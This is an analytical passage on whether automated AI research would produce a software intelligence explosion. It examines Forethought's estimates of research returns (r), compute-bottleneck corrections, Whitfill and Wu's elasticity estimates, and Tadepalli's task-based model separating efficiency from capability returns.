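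Davidson agreed that most of the progress would probably come from smarter systems rather than more of them. If a modest increase in ability is worth as much as tripling the number of researchers, and tripling them makes research 1.5 times as fast, he assumes that each further increase of the same size speeds up research by another factor of 1.5. The model represents these gains as an enormous number of copies, with each tripling helping as much as the last. Both the number of copies and the constant benefit from tripling them would be unrealistic for literal copies, but he hopes the two assumptions roughly cancel.

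Davidson also checked the size of the adjustment during that discussion. His median parameters imply that ten times as much effective training compute (compute multiplied by training efficiency) makes research four times as fast. A new calculation gave only 2.2 times, based on a survey in which researchers at AI labs estimated the gain from replacing typical colleagues with top experts, and on another researcher's estimate of how much compute such an improvement takes. Davidson called the gap fairly big and thought he might have given capability too much weight, though the lower number seemed to him to understate the value of smarter models.

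The model's parameter p, which measures how much extra parallel labour raises the pace of research, has a median of 0.3. A tenfold increase in effective compute is 3.32 doublings. If each of these is worth two doublings of software, research speeds up by 2^(0.3 × 2 × 3.32), or about 4 times. A speed-up of 2.2 times means that each is worth only about 1.1 doublings of software. Using 1.1 instead of 2 gives an r of about 0.7.

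The model also uses this factor of two to convert the 6-month doubling time of training efficiency into a 3-month doubling time of software, the simulation's starting pace before any speed-up from automation. An error in the conversion would therefore affect both the direction of the feedback loop and its assumed starting speed.

The next adjustment, for post-training, multiplies r by 1.45. Davidson and Houlden argue that fine-tuning, scaffolding and prompting also make models more capable and could let them think faster, but that the returns might diminish steeply if the underlying model stays the same. They don't derive the 1.45, but on a log scale it is close to the middle of the range allowed in March, from no effect to a factor of two.

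### Two cuts for fixed hardware

With a fixed stock of chips, labs could no longer run more experiments of a given size each year. The August paper cuts r by only a quarter for this, from 4 to 3, on the grounds that labs haven't been running more experiments at the scale of their largest models. But the paper's simulation gives labour half the weight in research input. Cutting r by half at this step instead would bring the final estimate to 0.8.

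Forethought also lowers its estimate to account for growth in hardware scale. As budgets grew, researchers kept getting larger machines than anyone had used before, and each new scale offered easy discoveries that nobody had made yet. On fixed hardware, researchers would stop getting these new opportunities.

To estimate the effect of growing hardware, Davidson and Houlden compare two measurements of efficiency in image recognition. OpenAI found that efficiency doubled every 16 months at a fixed level of performance, while Epoch AI found that it doubled every 9 months. Davidson and Houlden take OpenAI's figure as closer to progress without growing hardware, so they multiply r by 9/16, which lowers it from 3 to 1.7.

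This is the only downward adjustment that uses measured rates, but the OpenAI data end in 2019, Epoch AI's end in 2022, and the methods differ, so hardware scale may not explain the whole gap. The paper also points out that OpenAI's measure doesn't hold hardware constant. Matching an old result takes less and less compute, so the hardware being compared gets smaller over time, and progress on hardware of a constant size might be slightly faster.

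Epoch AI's estimate of 1.4 is roughly the growth rate of efficiency, based on a 9-month doubling time, divided by the growth rate of researchers. Multiplying it by 9/16 replaces that doubling time with OpenAI's 16 months. The result, about 0.8, is in effect OpenAI's rate of efficiency growth divided by the growth in Epoch AI's count of researchers. The final estimate exceeds one only because the adjustments for capability and post-training then raise it.

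Language-model experiments published later allow a similar comparison. Cunningham and colleagues quote rates of 0.41 a year at small scale and 0.92 at the frontier, in log terms. The ratio is 0.44, compared with 0.56 for vision, and using it would make the final adjusted estimate 0.93. But 0.44 may be too low, because a lab with a fixed but very large stock of chips would probably make faster progress than small experiments suggest.

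### How r falls near the limits of software

Davidson and Houlden assume that r falls by the same amount each time software doubles and reaches zero at the physical limits of fixed hardware. After half of those doublings, r is half its original value.

The final step applies this rule to the years before AI takes over the research. If r is 1.7 today and software can still improve by ten orders of magnitude, r falls by 0.17 with each tenfold gain. Forethought allows for three such gains by 2030, which lowers r by 0.51, to about 1.2. These gains take five years at Forethought's 6-month doubling time and six years at Epoch AI's slower rate for pretraining.

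If AI took over AI research earlier, r would be higher at that point. At the 6-month doubling time, two years of progress would reduce r only to about 1.5. Eth and Davidson likewise argued in March that the sooner AI can do all AI research, the more likely r is to still be above one.

Nobody has measured how far AI software is from its limits, so Forethought estimates the distance from comparisons with the human brain. It puts the computation in a human lifetime of learning at about 10^24 FLOP and assumes that the first AI able to do all AI research takes 10^28 FLOP to train. Matching the efficiency of human learning would then be an improvement of four orders of magnitude, and Forethought allows for two to six.

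Forethought expects the efficiency limit to lie well beyond the brain, partly because humans see so little data. The brain has about 10^14 synapses but takes in only about 10^9 pieces of data in thirty years, whereas the Chinchilla rule calls for 20 pieces of data per parameter. If that rule applied to brains, a much smaller model with far more data could learn as much with 4 to 5 orders of magnitude less compute. People also spend much of their learning time on things unrelated to their profession, and they could learn from far better material. By adding up guesses of this kind, Forethought arrives at a total of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 11.

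The chain and the simulation use slightly different distances. The chain uses 10 orders of magnitude, measured from today's systems. The simulation uses 11, measured from the point when AI has taken over, and a variant that starts from today's systems uses 14. If the chain used 14, the final value of r would be 1.3. A shorter distance changes the result more than a longer one. With 5 orders of magnitude r would be 0.7, and with 20 it would be 1.4.

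During the simulation, r continues to fall. It starts at 1.2, with 11 orders of magnitude of efficiency gains remaining, and reaches 1 after a sixth of those orders of magnitude, when software has become about 70 times as efficient. Progress accelerates slightly before that point and slows after it. With p at 0.3, the first doublings each take only about 3% less time than the one before. At the median, most of the speed in the simulation comes from the separate assumption that software progress becomes eight times as fast when AI takes over the research.

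When r is higher, progress accelerates more strongly and for longer. At an r of 2.5, the pace of progress doubles after about every five or six doublings of software. Forethought describes 2.5 as close to its median for cases where r is above one, but the median of those cases in its distribution is 1.9. At 1.9, the pace doubles after about every seven doublings of software.

The straight-line fall in returns is a convenient assumption, and the paper says it could easily be very wrong in either direction. Returns might worsen while software is still far from its limit if further gains need huge experiments that a fixed stock of chips can't run. They might also stay near their current level until software is within a factor of ten of the limit.

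### Counting efficiency alone

Because the conversion of capability into copies is speculative, Davidson and Houlden also estimate r from inference efficiency alone. They start again from 1.4 and lower it to about 1 because, under the Chinchilla rule, each doubling of training efficiency may bring only half a doubling of inference efficiency. They then raise the estimate to between 1 and 2 to allow for techniques that reduce the compute needed to run trained models, such as distillation and caching. They conclude that r is fairly likely to exceed 1 even if models never become more capable.

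This range of 1 to 2 isn't comparable with the main estimate of 1.2, because it leaves out that estimate's three downward adjustments, which are for experimental compute, hardware scale and the fall of r before 2030. Together they multiply r by about 0.3, which would lower the range to between 0.3 and 0.6. The full reduction may be too large, since caching or storing a model's parameters with fewer digits doesn't depend on ever larger training runs. But the adjustment for hardware scale alone would lower the range to between 0.6 and 1.1.

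On this evidence, a feedback loop that only produced more copies of the same AI researcher would probably slow down. Forethought's case for acceleration depends on the AI researchers also getting smarter.

### The range from 0.4 to 3.6

The simulation draws r from a log-uniform distribution between 0.4 and 3.6. These bounds are the median, 1.2, divided and multiplied by three. Davidson and Houlden chose this range rather than calculating it from the uncertainty in each step.

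The probability that r is above one is the share of the log range that lies above one:

ln(3.6/1) / ln(3.6/0.4) = 1.28 / 2.20 ≈ 58%

The paper rounds this to 60% in its statement that software progress will probably accelerate after AI takes over. The width hardly affects the result. A factor of two on either side of 1.2 gives 63%, and a factor of five gives 56%. The median matters much more:

| Median of r | Change to the chain | Probability that r is above one |
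|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Davidson's later check of the value of capability | 34% |
| 0.8 | Experimental compute cuts r by half instead of a quarter | 40% |
| 1.2 | None | 58% |
| 1.7 | No fall in r before AI takes over | 74% |

The bottom row corresponds to a variant in the paper that simulates the years of partial automation directly, so it drops the allowance for a fall before 2030 and uses a median of 1.7. It also places the limits of software further away. In this variant, the chance of ten years of AI progress within one year rises from 17% to 32%, while the chance of three years' progress barely changes, from 56% to 59%.

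The median also depends on the starting value. With the later steps unchanged, the ends of Epoch AI's interval for vision, 0.8 and 2.4, would give final values of 0.7 and 2.1. The OpenAI estimate of 0.96 would give 0.8, but that estimate already includes compute as an input, so the later cut for experiments would also need to change.

### Whether the errors cancel

A chain of rough adjustments can still give a reasonable answer if the errors are independent, because some will be too high and others too low. Suppose each of the five adjustments has a 90% interval of a factor of 1.5 in either direction. Combined with the interval for vision, independent errors would make the final estimate uncertain by a factor of about 2.9, close to the paper's factor of three. If all the errors were in the same direction, the factor would be about 13.

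Some of the errors are probably linked, because the cuts for experimental compute and for hardware scale both account for the rapid growth of compute while researchers made their discoveries. If the slower OpenAI rate already reflects part of the benefit of more compute for experiments, the chain of adjustments subtracts that part twice and makes r too low.

The adjustments for capability and post-training may also overlap, since much of what post-training adds is capability. That overlap would make r too high. Dropping both the post-training step and the cut for experiments leaves the final estimate at 1.1, so the two possible double counts would largely offset each other.

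Nothing similar offsets errors in the capability conversion, which is the largest upward step. Its two sources of evidence give factors of 1.7 and 2.5, and Davidson's own check gave a lower value than either. With every other step unchanged, the final r falls below one if the conversion factor is below about 1.7, the value the toy experiments suggest.

The simulation also draws r and p independently, although both depend on λα (r = λα/β and p = λα). A high draw of p with r unchanged therefore implies a higher β, meaning that research gets harder faster. Forethought defends this by arguing that its evidence concerns the ratio r and not its parts, so learning that λα is high should also raise its estimate of β. Its medians correspond to α = 0.5, λ = 0.6 and β = 0.25.

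### The dispute over presentation

In the online discussion, another reader objected that the paper looked far more rigorous than its inputs justified. It has a growth model, probability distributions and a simulation with thousands of random draws, but many of the inputs are guesses. The reader's main example was the distance to the limits of software, where the paper allows for a 3- to 30-fold gain from fundamental improvements to the brain's learning algorithm. The reader saw no argument in the paper against a 300-fold or three million-fold gain, and feared that people who skimmed it would greatly overestimate the evidence for the headline forecast.

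Davidson replied that the model is only four lines of code, and that the paper is long because it approaches each input from several angles. He thought dropping the simulation would make the forecast worse, since nobody could work out what the assumptions imply or try their own. He also pointed to the caveats in the paper, which gives its results to one significant figure and describes the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation. An earlier draft had more warnings, but reviewers found them excessive.

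He conceded part of the criticism, agreeing that the reader had picked out an especially ungrounded part of the estimate and that the true uncertainty about the limits was much wider than the simulated range. He also agreed to delete "exactly" from the paper's stated aim of forecasting "exactly how dramatic" a software intelligence explosion would be.

The objection applies less strongly to r than to the limits, because the estimate of r at least starts from measured data. But the 58% is no better supported than the median of 1.2 it is based on, and three of the five adjustments that produce that median rest mainly on judgement. Davidson counted the evidence on r as one reason to expect a modest explosion, since r could quite plausibly be below one already.

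## What changes when compute stops growing

Estimates of r are based on improvements that researchers made while their labs were getting more chips every year. In a software-only feedback loop, they would get no additional chips. The estimates therefore need a correction before they can be compared with 1, and its size depends on how well extra AI labour can replace experiments.

### Labour-only returns under a Cobb-Douglas function

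The simplest standard way to combine two inputs is the Cobb-Douglas production function:

R = L^(1 − s) · K^s

L is research labour, K is experimental compute and s is the compute share. A 1% rise in compute raises research input by s%, no matter how much compute the lab already has.

Suppose K is constant and AI systems supply the labour, so that L grows in proportion to software efficiency S. Research input then grows as S^(1 − s), and the law of motion becomes

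growth rate of S = constant · S^(λ(1 − s) − β)

Growth speeds up only if λ(1 − s) is larger than β. Dividing both by β gives the formula for labour-only returns in Forethought's model, with 1 − s as labour's weight:

r_cog = (1 − s) · λ/β = (1 − s) · r

With a compute share of two thirds, r_cog is a third of r, so progress accelerates only if r is above 3. Ho and Whitfill's estimate of r for OpenAI is 0.96, which gives an r_cog of about 0.32. With λ at 1, each doubling of software would then take about 63% longer than the one before, compared with 3% longer without the correction for fixed compute.

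Chan and colleagues' estimate from paper counts also falls below one after the correction for fixed compute, which divides r by three. Their central estimates of r for three fields of AI lie between 1.2 and 1.9, and the highest, for language models, drops to 0.63. Without the correction, they calculate, r values in this range would make progress ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation, if no other bottleneck emerged. With it, the same values imply that progress slows down.

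The compute share barely affects r but strongly affects r_cog, which is about 0.4 at a share of 0.59 and 0.23 at a share of 0.75. With Ho and Whitfill's growth rates, r_cog exceeds one only if the share is below about 0.16, far below either estimate for OpenAI.

The correction separates two trends that the historical record combines. The same result can be written as

r_cog = g_S / (g_L + g_K · s/(1 − s))

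which gives 1.1/(0.85 + 2 × 1.3), or 0.32. The ratio for staff alone, 1.29, is four times as large. In this model compute accounts for three quarters of the growth in research input. The efficiency data can't confirm that split. Staff and compute grew together, so the same trend could have arisen with compute doing most of the work or very little of it. The weights come entirely from OpenAI's budget.

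### Testing Forethought's cut from 4 to 3

The same reasoning applies to Forethought's August 2025 estimate, whose starting value is a ratio with no term for compute. If labour has weight α in research input, the fraction of that ratio that remains as labour-only returns is

α / (α + (1 − α) · g_K/g_L)

The table applies the simulation's own α of 0.5 to the value of 4.

| Growth of experimental compute, relative to growth of researchers | Fraction remaining | r after the cut |
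|---|---|---|
| No growth | 1 | 4 |
| A third as fast | 0.75 | 3 |
| Equally fast | 0.5 | 2 |
| 1.5 times as fast, as at OpenAI since late 2022 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Twice as fast | 0.33 | 1.3 |

Cutting the estimate from 4 to 3 is right only if experimental compute grew a third as fast as the number of researchers. If compute grew at least as fast, the estimate should be cut by at least half. At OpenAI's growth rates, Forethought's final estimate would be about 0.6 instead of 1.2.

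Compute in vision research probably grew quickly too. Forethought's March report estimates that compute in notable training runs has doubled about every six months since 2010, a log growth rate of 1.39 a year, while the number of vision researchers grew at a log rate of roughly 0.65 a year. If experimental compute kept pace with training runs, the bottom row of the table is the closest match. The report halved r to account for fixed hardware, which is correct when researchers and compute grow equally fast.

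Forethought chose the milder cut because the number of frontier-size experiments hasn't grown. If only those experiments count, the top row applies. It still makes some cut because more compute lets labs run more GPT-3-size experiments each year, which helps drive progress. It also thinks experiments are much less of a bottleneck for post-training. The step from 4 to 3 is in effect a compromise between counting only frontier-size experiments and counting all experimental compute.

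This defence works under a Cobb-Douglas function, where doubling labour always multiplies research input by the same factor. But if frontier-size experiments are essential and their number is fixed, a large AI workforce may soon have little left to do.

### The elasticity of substitution

Economists measure how easily one input replaces another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to researchers, a lab that minimizes its costs raises compute per researcher by σ%. A Cobb-Douglas function sets σ at exactly one. A more general function allows any constant value:

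R = (γ · K^ρ + (1 − γ) · L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here γ is the weight on compute. If σ is above one, labour and compute are substitutes, and labour alone can raise research input without limit. If σ is below one, they are complements, and research input can't exceed γ^(1/ρ) · K, however many researchers there are.

Whitfill and Wu derive the condition for explosive growth on fixed compute in each case. The table restates it in terms of r and β.

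| Elasticity of substitution | Condition for explosive growth |
|---|---|
| σ above 1 (substitutes) | r > 1 |
| σ = 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | (1 − γ) · r > 1 |
| σ below 1 (complements) | β < 0 |

The last condition doesn't contain r. A negative β means improvements get easier to find as software improves, so a human team of constant size would also produce explosive growth. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible.

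For example, suppose λ is 1 and β is 0.2, so r is 5. If labour can't replace compute at all (σ = 0), extra AI researchers add nothing to research input. Improvements still get harder to find, so each doubling of software takes about 15% longer than the one before.

If σ is below one but not zero, the loop can accelerate for a while. But the returns to labour alone equal r times labour's current weight in research input, and that weight shrinks as AI labour becomes abundant. Cunningham and colleagues also list a shortage of experimental compute as one reason the effect of better AI on research could weaken.

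### Whitfill and Wu's two estimates

Whitfill and Wu estimate σ from the choices labs have made. They assume that each lab uses the cheapest mix of researchers and compute for the amount of research it wants to do. The mix then follows

ln(K/L) = constant + σ · ln(w/q)

where w is the wage and q is the price of a unit of compute. The slope of this line is σ.

They fit it to 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, although the years they list for the four labs add up to 25. Headcounts come from PitchBook, a business database, and compute prices from cloud rental rates. Wages come partly from DeepMind's and OpenAI's financial accounts, and otherwise from sources such as job postings and salary websites.

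The research compute data are the weakest. Whitfill and Wu estimate the compute each lab used to train its published models in a year and take a third of that as its research compute, because The Information reported that ratio for OpenAI's spending in 2024. They apply the same ratio to every lab and year.

The estimated elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, σ, is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, or 0.66 after allowing for errors in the data. This would make them strong substitutes.

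Whitfill and Wu then replace compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a lab can run:

E = x · K/T

T is the compute used for training, and x reflects how much researchers can learn from smaller runs. If a run one-thousandth the size of a frontier run is just as informative, x is 1,000. Using this measure, the estimate of σ is −0.10 (standard error 0.18). σ cannot be negative in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value for perfect complements.

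The estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers, can fall from above 1 to below 1 when compute is counted in frontier-size experiments, because compute has become cheaper while those experiments have become more expensive. Suppose the price of compute falls to a quarter of its previous level relative to wages, and labs use eight times as much compute per researcher. Then σ is ln(8)/ln(4), or 1.5. If the largest training run grows 16-fold over the same period, a frontier-size experiment becomes four times as expensive relative to wages, and the number of such experiments per researcher halves. Measured this way, the same behaviour gives a σ of ln(2)/ln(4), or 0.5.

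Whitfill and Wu also repeated both estimates with different samples and methods. Standard errors are in brackets.

| Sample or method | σ with compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024, when AI may already have helped with research | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
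| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
| Local wages used to correct for reverse causation | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

The paper describes its results as qualitatively similar throughout. The estimated elasticity of substitution of 0.89 doesn't quite fit that description, because labour and compute are complements when the elasticity is below one, though 0.89 is close enough to one that the difference could be noise. That value would also leave plenty of room for progress, since with equal weights on labour and compute, research input could still rise about 300-fold before reaching its ceiling.

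The assumed one-third ratio is a bigger problem for the near-frontier estimate, because it makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant by construction. Training compute then appears in both the outcome and the controls of the regression, and wages and prices can explain only changes in headcount. A σ near zero means headcount barely responded to relative prices once training compute was held constant. Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio has changed over time.

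Even the level of the ratio between experiment compute and final training compute is uncertain. Josh You estimates that OpenAI used nine times as much compute for experiments as for final training runs in 2024, rather than a third as much. A constant error in the ratio wouldn't affect σ, but a trend in the ratio would.

Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the two versions. The raw-compute version has better data, but if it were correct, adding training compute to the regression should have left σ unchanged, and σ instead fell from 2.58 to about zero. Tadepalli also thinks experimental compute may be a strong complement to labour.

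### Davidson's case against a hard ceiling

In April 2025, before these estimates appeared, Davidson argued against a hard compute bottleneck in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* He was responding to researchers at Epoch AI, who had no estimate of σ for AI research and instead cited Oberfield and Raval's study of American manufacturing, which put σ at 0.7, or ρ at about −0.4.

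Davidson gives labour and compute equal weight and applies the function directly to the pace of software progress. If ρ is −0.4, unlimited AI labour with fixed compute could make progress at most about 6 times as fast as today. The maximum is 2 times today's pace if ρ is −1, 32 times if it is −0.2 and about 1,000 times if it is −0.1. Davidson was told that economic estimates of ρ for other industries range from −1.2 to −0.15.

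Davidson doubts that existing estimates of how easily labour can substitute for capital apply to AI research. They often come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, while a software intelligence explosion would raise it by several orders of magnitude. Most also measure how output responds over a short period. Longer-run estimates are closer to Cobb-Douglas, perhaps because firms eventually invent production methods that suit their new mix of inputs. He thinks fast AI researchers could reorganize their work in days or weeks.

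The estimates also measure only the effect of adding workers and leave out the effect of having better ones. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every colleague were as good as the top employee.

Davidson gives more weight to two other arguments. The first is that the implied ceilings are implausibly low. With unlimited AI labour, a lab could run smaller experiments, design them better, stop them as soon as the result was clear and optimize every part of its code. Factories have no close equivalent to some of these. He thinks a ceiling below 10 times is implausible and doubts one below 30, so he thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. He acknowledges that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling.

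AI could also improve by several routes, such as better scaffolding or extrapolation from small experiments, and only one has to work. The function treats research as a chain limited by its scarcest input. If each route has its own ρ, labs will use the one that compute constrains least.

Davidson concludes that compute is unlikely to stop a software intelligence explosion early on, because a ρ of −0.2 and a ρ of 0 give similar speeds of progress until labour has grown more than about 1,000-fold. But whether progress accelerates depends on labour's weight, which falls well before then.

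| AI labour relative to today's research labour | Labour's weight if ρ = 0 | If ρ = −0.2 | If ρ = −0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.06 |

With an r of 3, labour-only returns start at 1.5. If ρ is −0.2, they fall below one once labour has grown 32-fold, even though the pace of progress is still far below its ceiling.

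Forethought's August paper defines full automation as replacing each human researcher with 30 AI systems that think 30 times as fast, which multiplies labour by 900. With ρ at −0.2, r would then have to be about 5 for progress to accelerate further. The required r would be lower if faster or smarter researchers avoid the compute bottleneck better than additional ones do, as Davidson expects. Progress could be much faster than today even without accelerating.

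Davidson put the chance of a software intelligence explosion despite compute bottlenecks at 10–40%. He defined such an explosion as at least a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute within a year, without more hardware.

### Whether better software makes experiments cheaper

If training becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can train twice as many models of a given capability, so the number of experiments can grow even when the number of chips is fixed. In its March report, Forethought imagines software so efficient that a laptop can train a system of GPT-3's size, which would let every researcher run experiments of that size. In April, Davidson argued that such efficiency gains undermine the whole objection, which assumes that an essential input stays fixed.

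If the compute needed per experiment falls as fast as the compute needed to run an AI researcher, both research inputs grow in proportion to software efficiency. Fixed compute then no longer caps research input, even when σ is below one, and software progress accelerates if r exceeds 1. If the compute needed per experiment falls only half as fast, in log terms, and σ is below one, experiments become the scarce input and r has to exceed 2.

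The argument is much weaker against the Cobb-Douglas correction. Software also improved during the years covered by the data, so experiments were already getting cheaper. Ho and Whitfill measure compute in dollars, so this gain appears in their data as improvements being easier to find, which lowers β. Replacing 0.32 with 0.96 would count the gain twice.

To count efficiency gains only as a research input, we can add efficiency growth of 1.1 a year to compute growth of 1.3. The weighted growth of research input is then 0.67 × 2.4 + 0.33 × 0.85, or about 1.89, and r is 1.1/1.89, or 0.58, which is higher than 0.32 but still below one. Under a Cobb-Douglas function, the two ways of counting always give results on the same side of one. Experiments that need less compute could therefore raise r above one only if their compute requirements fell faster, relative to software progress, than they did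 in the past.

When compute is fixed, better algorithms don't let a lab run more useful experiments if those experiments have to be as large as frontier training runs. This is because, as Whitfill and Wu point out, a better algorithm raises the effective compute of experiments and of the frontier run by the same proportion. Forethought's March report acknowledges that once the best model is the size of GPT-12, experiments the size of GPT-3 may no longer be informative.

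Davidson replies that this bottleneck should already have slowed progress. The largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world can run fewer near-frontier experiments than it could ten years ago, yet algorithms have kept improving.

Whitfill and Wu's assumptions lead to a similar problem. If the number of near-frontier experiments was constant and labour couldn't replace them, research input did not grow from 2014 to 2024. Under the law of motion, steady progress with constant input requires a β of zero. More plausibly, smaller experiments also contributed, or researchers got better at learning from them, which would be a rise in x.

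Some results from small runs carry over to large ones. For example, OpenAI predicted certain properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. Chan and colleagues describe the overall evidence as mixed. They interpret the limited data as ruling out a software-driven explosion if experiments need proportionally more compute as frontier runs grow, but they consider it unclear whether experiments need to scale this way. Small experiments may reveal little about what works at ever larger scales, though further research could improve the extrapolation.

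## Estimates of 2026 that separate efficiency from capability

The estimates so far treat software progress as a single quantity, which combines efficiency (running more AI researchers on the same chips) with capability (making each one more able). Forethought needed a speculative exchange rate to convert one into the other. Two papers from the autumn of 2026 treat them separately. Tadepalli estimates returns for each and finds that the returns to efficiency are barely above one. Cunningham and colleagues calculate how much each gain in capability would have to speed up research, and conclude that current gains speed it up by less than that.

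### Tadepalli's task model

Tadepalli objects to the standard law of motion's assumption that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. He notes that under this law, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He instead divides research into many tasks, following a 2019 model of economic automation by Aghion, Jones and Jones.

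In this model, humans can do every task and AI can do only some. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work a unit of compute does on those tasks. On a fixed stock of chips, doubling efficiency doubles the supply of AI labour.

These definitions differ from everyday usage. If a model writes better code at the same cost, Tadepalli counts that as an efficiency gain, because AI could already write code. He still treats quality and quantity as interchangeable, but only within a task, where he finds the assumption easier to accept.

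The tasks are complements, so plentiful work on some can't fully make up for a shortage on others. The table applies his formula with his central value of 0.61 for the elasticity of substitution between tasks. It gives research output as a multiple of what the human researchers would produce alone.

| Share of tasks AI can do | AI labour 10 times human labour | AI labour 1,000 times human labour | Unlimited AI labour |
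|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.3 | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| 90% | 11 | about 210 | about 370 |
| 99% | 11 | about 960 | about 134,000 |

When AI can do only half the tasks, extra AI labour soon stops helping, because the humans can't keep up with the other half. Economists call this a Baumol effect. With AI labour at 10 times human labour, output stays at 11 however many more tasks AI learns to do, because the same chips have to cover more tasks and the total supply of work doesn't change.

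### Why both returns must exceed one

The table reflects two ceilings on research output R:

R ≤ L + X and R ≤ L · H^(−1/(1 − σ))

L is human labour, X is AI labour, H is the share of tasks that only humans can do, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Tadepalli assumes that as the general level of AI technology, A, rises, X grows as A^η and H shrinks as A^(−μ). As in the usual law, the growth rate of A is proportional to R^λ · A^(−β).

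If AI labour sets the limit, R eventually grows as A^η, and progress speeds up only if λη is larger than β. If the human-only tasks set the limit, R grows as A^(μ/(1 − σ)), and progress speeds up only if λμ/(1 − σ) is larger than β. Dividing by β gives two measures of returns:

- efficiency returns, r_E = λη/β
- capability returns, r_C = λμ/((1 − σ)β)

Efficiency returns are the number of times AI labour doubles when cumulative research doubles. Capability returns are the same measure for the ceiling set by human-only tasks. The smaller of the two determines whether progress eventually accelerates, so a software intelligence explosion requires both to exceed one.

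The condition applies to the long run. Progress could speed up for a while and then slow down, or the reverse, before the smaller number determines the trend. The human-only share never reaches zero in the model, so the model doesn't cover what would happen once AI did every research task.

### Efficiency returns of 1.07

With steady growth, efficiency returns are the familiar ratio of growth rates. Tadepalli divides his pooled rate of efficiency growth, 0.92 a year, by staff growth at the frontier labs, 0.86 a year:

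r_E = 0.92 / 0.86 ≈ 1.07

Each doubling of cumulative research therefore makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, just above the threshold of 2, which corresponds to returns of one. The estimated returns are about 1.1, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. They would be exactly one if efficiency doubled every 9.7 months instead of every nine. Using only the measurement from inference prices would give returns of 1.36, and using only the training gains that are equal at every scale would give 0.10.

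For comparison, Tadepalli lists published estimates that include Ho and Whitfill's figure for language models, based on paper counts, as 1.89 (range 1.07 to 3.21). His own figure is probably lower because of the denominator, as with the ratio for OpenAI.

The model leaves out experimental compute, which Tadepalli calls one of the biggest potential bottlenecks to an explosion. He presents the paper as a theory of what AI labour can contribute, not a full account of compute. The omission raises the estimate. Dividing by the weighted input growth of 1.15 instead lowers returns to 0.80. If labour also has a third of the weight in research input, labour-only returns are about 0.27.

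The two growth rates also cover different periods, since the staff figures start more than a year before the inference-price data.

### From time horizons to capability returns

Nobody has a list of all AI research tasks that shows which ones AI can do. Anthropic has sorted its own model research into 378 categories and rated how automated each one is, but has published only the totals. Tadepalli therefore infers capability growth from METR's time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

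He assumes that a model can do every task shorter than its horizon and no longer ones. The share of research it can do is then the share of research hours that people spend on tasks shorter than the horizon. To calculate how quickly that share grows, he needs to know how working hours are spread across task lengths.

For long tasks, he assumes a Pareto distribution, in which the share of hours in tasks longer than T falls as T^(−k). He estimates k at 1.31 from METR's tasks. Doubling the horizon then removes 1 − 2^(−1.31), or about 60%, of the remaining human-only work, however long the horizon already is.

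METR's horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, a log rate of 1.93 a year. Part of that growth came from larger training runs, which would stop on fixed chips. Tadepalli attributes 46% to software, based on estimates that software improves training efficiency at 1.27 a year while training compute grows at 1.50. The human-only share therefore shrinks at

1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93 ≈ 1.16 a year

and capability returns are

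r_C = 1.16 / ((1 − 0.61) × 0.86) ≈ 3.45

Every doubling of cumulative research cuts the human-only share by a factor of about 2.5, which raises the human ceiling on research output about 11-fold.

The estimate of k comes from very little data. Tadepalli starts the fit at four hours, and only 15 of his 96 tasks with measured human times take longer than that. The longest takes 18.5 hours. Starting the fit at one hour lowers both k, to 0.52, and capability returns, to about 1.4. A study of software developers gives a k of 1.87, but the developers were asked to contribute jobs of two hours or less.

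METR also chose its tasks to test AI systems, and they are not a sample of researchers' daily work. METR acknowledges that their clear goals and automatic scoring make them different from real work. In the fitted distribution, a model with a 16-hour horizon could already do about 88% of the work. Real research projects can last for months, so the true share is probably much lower. An error in this share wouldn't matter if the share of work only humans can do still shrank at the same rate, but the data contain no tasks long enough to check that.

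The other uncertain input is the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ). Tadepalli says no estimate of it exists for AI research, so he takes 0.61 from GATE, Epoch AI's economic model of automation. If human work on the remaining tasks were irreplaceable (σ = 0), capability returns would fall from 3.45 to about 1.35. They would fall from 3.45 to about 2.3 if he used the time horizon's slower growth since 2019, a doubling every 196 days.

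### The simulation

Tadepalli draws each of the six inputs at random from a range, repeats this 200,000 times, and counts how often both returns exceed one.

| Result of the draw | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both returns exceed one, so an explosion occurs | 49% |
| Only capability returns exceed one | 37% |
| Only efficiency returns exceed one | 7% |
| Neither exceeds one | 7% |

Efficiency returns exceed one in 56% of draws and capability returns in 85%. If the two were independent, both would exceed one in about 48% of draws. The actual share is slightly higher because slow growth in research staff raises both returns.

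In the simulation, capability returns have a median of 2.01 (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22), well below the central estimate of 3.45, because the ranges for k and σ extend much further below their central values than above them. The smaller of the two returns has a median of 0.99, just below the threshold, even though both central estimates are above it.

Efficiency returns are smaller than capability returns in 80% of draws. Tadepalli considers this result more robust than the 49%, since it doesn't depend on whether either number is above or below one. It still depends on the data behind k, because a low k makes capability returns the smaller of the two more often. He also warns against reading 49% as the probability of an explosion, because it is a share of draws from ranges he chose to span the published evidence.

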